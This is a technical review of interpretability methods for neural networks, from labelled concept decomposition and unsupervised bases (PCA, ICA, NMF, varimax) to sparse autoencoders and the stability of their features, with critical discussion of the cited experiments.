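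Random directions, which have no meaning, provide a baseline. By a rough calculation, removing the best seven of 660 random directions would leave about 95% of the length in 512 dimensions and 99% in 2,048. So if 65.9% is a share of length, the real concept vectors did far better than random ones would.

Random directions are a weak baseline, however, as they were in the rotation experiments. Concept classifiers and class weights are both trained on the same kind of activations, and they may overlap for that reason alone. A fairer control would retrain the concept classifiers with labels shuffled between images. A stricter one would mix the 660 real vectors at random into 660 new ones. These would span the same space, but each would blend many concepts. Zhou and colleagues report no control of this kind, so the residual is hard to interpret whether it is large or small.

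A residual could also be small because a concept classifier has learned to detect the class itself. If the "toilet" classifier had learned to recognise bathrooms, its vector would resemble the class weights for "bathroom". The residual would then be small, but the explanation would be close to circular. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

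That comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for another task. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers also have to locate a concept within an image, so the "toilet" classifier must reject the rest of the bathroom, which should make disguised classes less common. But the finding still casts doubt on the simple idea that a network first detects a toilet and a shower and then infers a bathroom.

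### What human raters preferred

Zhou and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge the explanations. Each worker saw one image, one prediction and two explanations of that prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. An explanation had at most four heatmaps, each reduced to a mask over the top 20% of pixels, and a heatmap could be labelled with a concept.

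In the first experiment, both robots were the same network, explained by two different methods. At least 40 workers made 200 comparisons for each network and pair of methods. On average, they found the explanations from interpretable basis decomposition more reasonable than those from class activation maps, Grad-CAM and labelled single neurons, for every network tested. Zhou and colleagues had expected a bias towards simpler explanations, so they found it interesting that raters preferred several named heatmaps to one.

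The workers' preference is good evidence that people like these explanations, but not that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what the network actually computed. One worker preferred the method's explanation for a locker room because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than the network. The workers knew nothing about the network's weights, so they could not check an explanation against them.

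An explanation can look reasonable without being faithful. If VGG16 really did recognise a crosswalk partly by features of aeroplanes, a faithful explanation would include "airplane" and look unreasonable, while an invented one that listed "road" and "person" would look fine. Zhou and colleagues call their explanations "more faithful and interpretable" on the strength of these ratings, but the ratings only support the claim that they are more interpretable.

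The second experiment comes closer to testing whether explanations carry information about the network. Both robots used the same explanation method, but one was always ResNet-50 and the other was a different network that made the same prediction. With interpretable basis decomposition, workers rated ResNet-50 as more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18. They told the networks apart better than with class activation maps, and about as well as or marginally better than with Grad-CAM. When the other robot was a mirror-image version of ResNet-50, workers mostly rated the two as equal, as they should have.

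So the explanations do reflect some real difference between the networks, but workers may have been noticing the quality of the labels rather than a difference in how the networks reach their decisions. The concept classifiers are least precise for AlexNet and most precise for ResNet-50, and imprecise classifiers produce odd labels.

Asking people to predict a network's output is a more demanding test than asking which explanation they like. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran this test with 125 participants in their study of overlooked factors, using weighted lists of concepts as explanations. Participants shown eight concepts predicted the output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those shown example images instead. Individual results varied so widely that this is little or no advantage. Longer lists were also harder to use. Participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts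 in an image when there were eight and 57% when there were 32, and most wanted no more than 32. A list long enough to shrink the residual substantially may therefore be too long for people to read.

### A test that removes parts of the image

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* includes a test that does not depend on human opinion. Chormai and colleagues split a network's activation space into four parts and made a heatmap for each using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the layers to the pixels. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from the image, starting with those ranked highest in each heatmap, and filled the holes from the surrounding pixels. If the four heatmaps identify different evidence that the network needs, the class score should fall quickly. They measured the area under the curve of the class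 score as patches were removed, so lower is better.

They ran interpretable basis decomposition on seven scene classes, with the ResNet-18 and the concept vectors that Zhou and colleagues had released.

| How the activations were divided | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Not divided (one heatmap) | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 3.23 |
| Interpretable basis decomposition | 2.57 |
| Subspaces fitted to the activations | 2.40 |
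| Subspaces fitted to what affects the class score | 2.16 |

The random subspaces provide something like the missing control. They improved on a single heatmap by 0.37, while the concept vectors improved on it by 1.03, so roughly a third of the gain could come from dividing the activations in any way. The rest suggests that the concept vectors pick out separate regions that matter to the network. The error bars are as large as 0.40, so the concept vectors' lead over the random subspaces is reasonably convincing, but the gap between them and the activation-fitted subspaces is not.

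The concept vectors were also at a disadvantage because each is a single direction, whereas each of the other subspaces had 128 dimensions and the four together covered the whole layer. The winning method, Chormai and colleagues' own, fitted its subspaces to thousands of activation vectors from the class in question and looked for distinct sources of evidence, which is close to what the test measures. Given these differences, 2.57 seems a respectable score for the concept vectors.

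Neither the test nor the residual checks whether the concept labels are correct. The test would give the same result if the concept vectors had no labels, and the two methods that did best have none. Because the test removes pieces of the image, it shows whether a heatmap is in the right place. Testing whether the network uses the direction itself requires changing the activations.

### Features without names

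Zhou and colleagues think the residual might stay large even with a vast vocabulary, because decisions may rest on "visual features that do not correspond to any natural human concepts". A large enough set of independent vectors would remove the residual, but only by building the unnamed features out of unrelated named ones, which would not make the network any easier to understand.

How much of the residual consists of such features is unknown, but ELUDE provides a hint that some of it is merely unlabelled. After using the attributes to explain the 16 groups of scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues needed only eight more dimensions of the activation space to complete the explanation. They looked at the images that most strongly activated directions in spaces of this kind and found themes such as bowling alleys and castle-like buildings, which have ordinary names but were not in the list of attributes.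 These names are guesses until someone labels the themes and checks them, because the top images for a direction can suggest a theme that does not hold across a whole dataset, as they did for Szegedy and colleagues.

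## Finding an interpretable basis without labels

Interpretable basis decomposition can use only the concepts that someone has labelled, and everything else ends up in the residual. Several research groups have therefore looked for meaningful directions using only the activation vectors, and named them afterwards. Rotating the axes loses no information, so some other property of the data has to distinguish the meaningful axes from the others.

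### Why variance cannot choose the axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose new axes for a set of vectors. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses only the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose that sky and grass occur independently, each with strength 1 at 10% of image locations and strength 0 elsewhere. Each has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and their covariance is zero, so the covariance matrix is C = 0.09 I, where I is the identity matrix. Rotating the activations by Q turns this into

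Q C Qᵀ = 0.09 Q Qᵀ = 0.09 I

which is the same matrix. The variance is 0.09 in every direction, so PCA has no reason to prefer the sky and grass axes to any others.

Principal component analysis finds a unique set of directions when the variances along them are unequal, but these directions match the concepts only if the concepts lie at right angles. If two equally variable, uncorrelated concepts lie 60 degrees apart, the first principal component points halfway between them.

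### How sparsity breaks the tie

Covariance does not capture that most locations contain only one of the two concepts, or neither. A location with only sky has the activation vector (1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation it becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the sum rises to 1.41.

| Location | Sum of absolute values, original axes | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
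| Only sky | 1 | 1.41 |
| Only grass | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

With each concept at 10% of locations, the average sum is 0.20 on the original axes and 0.27 after the rotation, so choosing the rotation with the smallest average recovers the sky and grass axes. But in the last row of the table the sum is smaller on the wrong axes, so the method depends on the concepts being rare enough. In this example, each concept must be present at fewer than about 59% of locations. Above that, the 45-degree rotation has the smallest average.

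Independent component analysis (ICA) breaks the tie in a related way. It assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of independent sources. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, after which the covariance matrix can't distinguish one rotation from another. Then it picks the rotation whose coordinates are distributed least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, can measure the difference. In the example, it is 8.1 along the sky axis and 5.6 along an axis rotated by 45 degrees.

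ICA can also separate sources whose directions are not at right angles, because its rescaling step makes them perpendicular. It recovers the sources, except for their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, there are no more of them than dimensions, and at most one is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud of points, so no method can find preferred axes in it.

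Image concepts often violate the independence condition. If sky and sea always appeared together, every method described here would tend to find a single "seaside" direction, because the activations would contain no evidence for splitting it, even though people have separate words for sky and sea. Superposed concepts violate the condition on dimensions.

Each method relies on an assumption about what concepts are like. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Locatello and colleagues that finding meaningful hidden factors without labels is ill-posed unless one makes such assumptions. It is therefore important to ask which assumption each method makes and whether the layer in question is likely to satisfy it.

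### A basis in which each patch has few concepts

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) applied the sparsity assumption to image classifiers in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. An image patch from a red car is "car" and "red", but not "plane", "sky" or "white", so in a good basis only a few readings should be high at each location. They started from the neuron axes and searched for a rotation of the layer with this property.

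Each direction w in the new basis gets a threshold b, and its output for the activation vector a is

y = σ((w · a − b) / M)

where σ is the sigmoid function and M sets how gradually the output rises from 0 to 1. An output above 0.5 assigns the patch to that direction. The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Outputs spread over many directions | A patch could belong to many concepts |
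| Maximum activation | Low outputs from a patch's strongest directions | A patch could belong to no concept |
| Inactive classifier | Directions with too few patches | One direction could take all the patches |
| Maximum margin | Small values of M | Patches could lie very close to a threshold |

The sparsity loss is the entropy of a patch's outputs after rescaling them to add up to 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and so do outputs of 0.09 and 0.01, even though neither of those exceeds 0.5, so the second loss is necessary. The third loss matters just as much in practice. When Doumanoglou and colleagues removed it, the directions they found matched labelled regions much worse overall than the neurons did.

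They trained the basis on Broden images without using the labels. They then gave each direction the Broden label with the highest IoU, and measured the IoU again on held-out images. One score is in effect the sum of these IoUs over all directions. The other counts each label once, using the direction with the highest IoU for that label, so it tends to be higher when the directions cover more labels.

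For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the new basis beat the neurons on both scores. For a version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, it clearly beat them on the total but only matched them on variety. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds. Network Dissection's rule sets each neuron's threshold so that the neuron is active at 0.5% of locations, while the new directions used learned thresholds. Using the same kind of threshold for both would have isolated the effect of the rotation.

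On object and part labels, the unlabelled method had a higher total than interpretable basis decomposition, but the latter's 660 labelled concept vectors had much more variety. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the labelled method is limited by having one direction per concept, while theirs can use several. That is possible, but the total also rises whenever several directions match the same easy concept. Even the neurons of VGG16 had a higher total than the labelled vectors. Variety seems the better guide to how many concepts a basis makes readable, and labels increased it a great deal.

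### Must the directions be at right angles?

A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, and Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that this suits most concepts. If the directions for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, cars would tend to register as red. The directions for concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", could be more than 90 degrees apart, but the directions in a large set cannot all be much more than 90 degrees apart. The researchers concede that the argument fails for concepts that occur together, such as "car" and "car door".

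They measured the angles between the concept vectors from interpretable basis decomposition. The average was 85.7 degrees in ResNet-18 and 88.2 in VGG16, which they took as support. But random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also about 90 degrees apart, with a typical deviation of 2.5 degrees, so averages close to 90 are weak evidence. The smallest angle in ResNet-18 was 45.5 degrees, which is too small for a rotation to represent that pair of concepts accurately.

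Doumanoglou and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 with encoding-decoding direction pairs. Their method still assumes that each patch has few concepts, but it learns two directions for each concept, one for reading it and one for writing it. It estimates the writing direction with Haufe and colleagues' covariance formula, using only the patches where the concept is present. Applied to all patches, the formula would mix some negative "tree" into the direction for "car", because the two concepts exclude each other and are therefore negatively correlated. A further loss makes each reading direction perpendicular to the writing directions of the other concepts.

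The later method also uses the network's weights. It shifts every patch of an image to a point where all the concept detectors are exactly at their thresholds, and penalises the directions if the network still makes a confident prediction. The reasoning is that the prediction should be uncertain when all the concepts in the image are ambiguous. One version allows any shift, while the other allows only shifts along the writing directions.

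Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three concepts in eight dimensions, plus two sources of irrelevant variation. The true writing directions were not at right angles to each other, so PCA could not have recovered them. The method identified every patch's concept correctly and recovered the writing directions almost perfectly. They generated the data from the model that the method assumes, so this test shows that the search works when its assumptions hold.

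They then applied it to five trained image networks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 512 directions in each set:

| Directions | Distinct concepts matched | Precision | Recall | Patches assigned to a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 204 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 49% |
| PCA | 63 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 77% |
| Direction pairs, any shift | 264 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 86% |
| Direction pairs, restricted shift | 269 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 86% |

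Precision is the share of a direction's patches that have its label, and recall is the share of all patches with that label that are among the direction's patches. PCA did far worse than the neurons, as one would expect if concepts do not line up with the directions of greatest variance. The direction pairs did best. The neurons and the pairs each had about 410 directions that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04, but fewer of the directions in the pairs shared a label, so they matched more distinct concepts.

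The advantage was large in three of the other four networks but small in VGG16, where precision was 0.61 for the pairs and 0.58 for the neurons. In most of the networks, predictions were slightly less sensitive to the new directions than to the PCA directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects more classes than a purer one, which affects only a few.

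They also checked whether the two directions in each pair belong together. They altered the pixels of an image that contained a concept to raise the reading, and recorded how the activation vector moved. For about 90% of the pairs in two networks, the cosine between this movement and the writing direction was above 0.7. The agreement was clearly worse without the restriction to patches that contain the concept.

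Having both directions gives a new way to divide up a class score. A concept's contribution at one location is the dot product of the class weight vector with the writing direction, multiplied by the difference between the concept's reading there and its reading at the point of greatest uncertainty. Unlike the terms in interpretable basis decomposition, this dot product can be negative, so an explanation can include evidence against a label. Some of the score is still left in a residual.

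### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Another way to choose between bases that fit the data equally well is to forbid negative numbers, which rules out the 45-degree rotation because it gives pure grass a negative coordinate. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for a small number of non-negative vectors that reproduce the data when added together with non-negative weights. Since the vectors cannot cancel each other, each one tends to stand for a part that is either present or absent.

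Fel, Picard and colleagues used this to explain image classifiers in *CRAFT* (2022), short for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization. They start from random crops of images of one class, for which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example "parachute". The activation vectors of the n crops form the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each of p neurons. The method then solves

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with all entries of U and W at least zero

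by minimising the squared error. The r columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For a new image, W stays fixed and non-negative least squares finds the amounts. To split a concept into finer ones, the method repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, using only crops that contain the concept.

NMF can have more than one solution. The activation vectors (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) are non-negative combinations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Adding a crop of pure sky, (1, 0), rules out the second pair, because (1, 0) would need a negative amount of (1, 2). NMF therefore works best when some crops contain almost only one concept, which is probably one reason for using crops instead of whole images.

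The method also needs non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU, and cannot represent a concept whose presence lowers some neurons' values. If the number of concepts equals the number of neurons, the neuron axes are already a perfect solution. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, NMF with 448 directions matched 194 distinct concepts, slightly fewer than the 512 individual neurons did. They ran NMF on images of all kinds, whereas CRAFT works on one class at a time, so this is not a test of CRAFT.

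Bhusal and colleagues identified a more serious problem. Even a small reconstruction error can change a network's decision. Suppose that the activation vector is (10, 1) and the reconstruction is (10, 0), which loses only 1% of the squared length. If the class weights for "train" minus those for "bus" are (−0.05, 1), the difference between the two scores goes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label changes from "train" to "bus". NMF mainly captures large variations in the activations, which may not be the ones that determine the class.

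The researchers took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Only 40% of the predictions for the class "train" stayed correct. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the predicted probabilities, and it kept all of them correct. That result is expected, since the penalty targets almost the same quantity as the test. The 40% figure is more informative because it means CRAFT's concepts can leave out something the network needs.

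### A test for preferred axes in CLIP

Every method so far returns a set of directions, even when the data are pure noise. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for whether the data have any preferred axes. They applied it to CLIP's embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent images.

They first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, so that differences in variance alone would not count as structure. They also removed the first component, which mostly reflected the average embedding. To simulate data without preferred axes, they gave each image's vector its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any direction that the images share. The test measures how often these rotated versions score as highly as the real data.

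One score is the average distance of the coordinates' kurtosis from 3. The other comes from varimax, a method psychologists have used since the 1950s to make statistical factors easier to interpret. Varimax finds the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared coordinates, so that each coordinate is large for a few images and close to zero for the rest.

For ImageNet photographs, both scores were far above those of the scrambled versions. Zhao and colleagues ran two controls, with 10,000 vectors in each.

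| Data | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of embeddings | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CLIP embeddings of images of random noise | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The second control suggests that the preferred axes appear when CLIP processes real photographs and are not simply a product of its architecture or weights.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that varimax finds the true axes, apart from order and sign, if the concepts are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. A concept that is either present with strength 1 or absent meets the second condition if it occurs in fewer than about 21% of images. But data can pass the test without meeting these conditions. For example, two equal, overlapping clusters on opposite sides of the centre have a preferred axis, but the kurtosis along it can be as low as 2.5. ImageNet photographs come in 1,000 classes, so clusters alone might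 be enough to pass the test.

The strongest evidence that the axes are useful comes from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The researchers reduced CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings to 50 varimax concepts and removed those that described backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Keeping all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so the gain came from removing the background concepts, not the compression. On a set of celebrity portraits, the same procedure raised the worst group's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

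### Groups of neurons in language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) extended matrix factorisation to language models. They studied the neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. These neurons can have negative values, so they used a variant called semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative entries in the concept vectors but still requires the amount of each concept to be non-negative.

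They also kept only the largest 1% of entries in each concept vector and set the rest to zero. Each concept therefore uses few neurons, which is a different kind of sparsity from the sky and grass example, where each input contained few concepts. The method assumes that the neuron axes are at least somewhat special, which is plausible directly after a nonlinear function but not in the residual stream.

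The training data consisted of only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. From these, the researchers extracted between 100 and 400 concept vectors per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini then described what the strongest examples for each vector had in common. To check each description, the researchers generated five new sentences that fitted it and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the activations for each group matched the vector. More than three quarters of the vectors matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones.

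Another test, steering, adds a vector to the activations as the model generates text and checks whether the text moves toward the concept. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The new vectors beat sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat the difference of means, which requires labelled examples. But the absolute scores were low. In Llama, the average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in a late one.

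Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of the comparison autoencoders on the same 200 sentences as the factorisation, with the same number of directions, and found it hard to avoid directions that were active too often or never. This is good evidence that factorisation works better on small datasets, but little evidence of how the methods would compare with more data. Factorisation also steered better than the other comparison autoencoders, which were public and trained on far more data.

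The vectors for the days of the week show how a concept can be spread across neurons. All seven shared a core group of neurons, and each also had some of its own. The researchers amplified each group in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's scores for the names of the days.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
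| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday's own | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

For all seven days, a day's own neurons raised that day more than any other, which would be very unlikely for arbitrary groups of neurons. Someone who inspected a core neuron alone could reasonably call it a "weekday" neuron, but would not learn which day the model was representing, because that depends on the combination of neurons.

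Shafran and colleagues also looked for this kind of hierarchy more generally by factorising the concept vectors into broader ones. In Llama, 46% of the words promoted by the narrower vectors were also among the top words promoted by the broader vector above them. For unrelated pairs of broad and narrow vectors, the overlap was 5%.

### Naming a direction afterwards

A direction found without labels has no name, and every method of naming it can go wrong. Matching it to labelled images always produces a best match, even if the right label is missing from the list. The name can also be too broad. In ResNet-18, the direction pairs had a precision of about 0.8 but a recall of only about 0.2. A typical direction labelled "skyscraper" might therefore respond mostly to skyscrapers but miss about four fifths of them, perhaps because it detects only a certain kind of façade.

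CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so concepts can be named without labelled images. From a pool of written descriptions, Zhao and colleagues chose those with the largest dot products with each concept vector. One concept's top images showed butterflies feeding on flowers, and its descriptions matched. Another's showed screws, but its descriptions included two drumsticks, bassoon reeds and a pencil factory. The concept may be something like "thin rods", which the pool apparently did not describe well. "Picture with two drumsticks" was also among the top descriptions for an unrotated component whose images mixed screws with knitwear, so a specific name does not guarantee a coherent concept.

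Varimax and ICA cannot determine which end of an axis is positive, and the two ends may represent different things. Shafran and colleagues tried each vector and its negative when steering, because some vectors suppress a concept instead of promoting it.

They also named vectors in two ways. In early layers, they described the inputs that activated a vector most strongly, and in later layers, they described the words whose scores it raised or lowered most. The two descriptions may differ, since a vector that responds to questions might raise the scores of words that begin an answer. A name should therefore specify whether it describes what activates the vector or how the vector affects the output.

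Shafran and colleagues tested each name on new examples, which is a clear improvement on inspecting the top few. But their instructions asked for neutral sentences on a completely unrelated topic. A vector that responds to any weekday would pass this test with the name "Monday", because it would respond to a sentence about Monday and not to one about cooking. Using sentences about Tuesday as the neutral examples would expose the mistake.

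## Dictionaries with more directions than neurons

A layer in superposition represents more concepts than a basis has directions. Researchers therefore need a larger set of directions, but an activation vector is no longer guaranteed to have only one decomposition.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues' example has three concepts in a plane, with concept vectors of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart:

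d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A rotation can put one axis along d₁, but the other axis has to represent both remaining concepts, with a reading of 0.87 for concept 2 and −0.87 for concept 3. The problem remains even if the axes don't have to be at right angles. d₁ and d₂ form a basis of the plane, but in that basis d₃ equals −d₁ − d₂, so concept 3 looks like negative amounts of concepts 1 and 2.

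One can instead take a reading along each of the three vectors and apply a threshold. When concept 1 is present alone, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the threshold picks out concept 1.

The coefficients are no longer unique, though. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to every coefficient changes nothing:

(1, 0) = (1 + t) d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃

This describes concept 1 alone when t = 0, and two parts of concept 1 plus one part of each of the others when t = 1. We can choose between these descriptions with a sparsity rule, like the one that singled out the sky and grass axes. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1 when t = 0, 4 when t = 1 and 2 when t = −1, and the sum is smallest when t = 0.

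Sparsity alone can still give the wrong answer. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87), which equals −d₃. The sparsest description is therefore concept 3 at strength −1. Forbidding negative coefficients rules this out and leaves the correct answer, concepts 1 and 2 at strength 1 each. Even with this rule, the method fails when all three concepts are present. If the true strengths are 1, 1 and 0.5, it returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

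### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real layer, nobody knows the concept vectors in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and a way to compute the coefficients at the same time. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a reading direction, and the nonlinear function σ sets most of the coefficients in f to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as â. Each column of W_dec is a writing direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, with its reading direction, coefficient and writing direction.

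In the ReLU version, σ is the ReLU function, and training minimises

|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients, and a larger λ makes them sparser but increases the error. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the coefficients, without making the coefficients any sparser.

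The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. Suppose one feature with a coefficient of 1 would rebuild an activation vector exactly. With a coefficient of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives a coefficient of 0.9.

The Top-K version avoids this shrinkage. It keeps the K largest entries of W_enc a + b_enc, sets the rest to zero (along with any negative ones among the K), and minimises only |a − â|². Researchers often add a small term to this loss to revive features that have stopped activating. A drawback of this version is that it uses the same K for simple and complicated inputs.

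We can test a ReLU encoder by using the three vectors as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with no biases. It gets the strength of any single concept right, but when two are present it halves both strengths, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Correct strengths exist for every single concept and every pair, but a single ReLU layer is too simple to compute them all, whatever its weights and biases.

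### Dictionaries, bases and labelled concepts

| | Basis | Labelled concept vectors | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | Same as the number of neurons | One for each labelled concept | Chosen by the researcher, usually several times the number of neurons |
| Source of the directions | Any independent set | Labelled examples | Unlabelled activation vectors |
| Coefficients | Only one possible set | Depend on the fitting rule | Depend on the sparsity rule and the encoder |
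| Names | None needed | Known from the start | Added afterwards |
| Left over | Nothing | Residual | Reconstruction error |

A labelled list can also contain more concepts than there are neurons, as it did when Zhou and colleagues decomposed ResNet-18's class weights. But they trained each concept vector separately, whereas an SAE's directions are trained together to reconstruct the activations. An SAE can therefore include directions for things nobody labelled and leave out a labelled concept that contributes little to the activations.

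Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Archetypal SAE* that SAEs and several older methods all approximate a matrix of activation vectors by a matrix of coefficients times a dictionary. PCA requires the dictionary's directions to be at right angles, non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, and an SAE limits how many coefficients are active and computes them with a small network. On the vision model DINOv2, a Top-K SAE accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the activations, compared with 67.4% and 55.5% for two variants of matrix factorisation. SAEs are better at rebuilding activations, but many different dictionaries can do this about equally well.

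### Features that split and combine as the dictionary grows

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

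One way to test an SAE for completeness is to insert features from a larger SAE into it. Reconstruction improves if the new feature adds something the smaller SAE missed, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already has a similar feature, which is then counted twice. Both happened, and features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction. One such feature, from the SAE with 1,536 features, responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest relatives in the SAE with 768 features had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Some features were therefore missing from the smaller dictionaries, not just represented more coarsely.

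Other features split in larger SAEs. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, compare dictionary size to the resolution of an instrument, where a finer setting separates a "scientist" feature into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. On this view, no single size is always correct, and the choice depends on how much detail one needs.

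A larger dictionary can also combine concepts that the network keeps separate. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions, and represents each coloured shape as the sum of its colour and shape directions. A dictionary with six features describes a blue square with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine features, one for each pairing, uses a single coefficient of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The second dictionary has a lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. In Olah's example, the layer does have a neuron for each pairing. The penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary in both networks, so finding a "blue square" feature does not show whether the network represents colour and shape separately or as pairings.

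Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

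The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation among the features. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the features share a lot of structure. But almost half of the variation remains unexplained, and even if the vector for "Einstein" is close to a sum of other vectors, the network may not build it from those parts. The result is good evidence that many features can be broken down further, but it doesn't establish what their basic parts are.

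### Features that absorb others

Absorption is a similar effect in which a general feature stops responding to some of its own examples. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that fails to activate on "short". Suppose the layer represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself. An SAE can activate both features, at a penalty of 2, or it can point the "short" feature along the sum and activate only that one, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 but leaves the S feature inactive.

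Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature still looks right. Its strongest examples all start with S, so finding the gaps requires checking every S word. A detector based on this feature would miss "short".

### Features that change with the random seed

Training the same SAE twice can give different dictionaries, even at a fixed size. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different random seeds, matched the features of each pair of runs one to one as well as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities between matched features. Identical dictionaries would score 1, and the Top-K SAE scored 0.54.

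An average cosine of 0.54 suggests, as a first approximation, that about half of the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new, but it could also mean that every feature moves by about 57 degrees. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities for GPT-2 by training 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed and counting how often each feature reappeared in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none, so the dictionary was a mixture of stable and unstable features.

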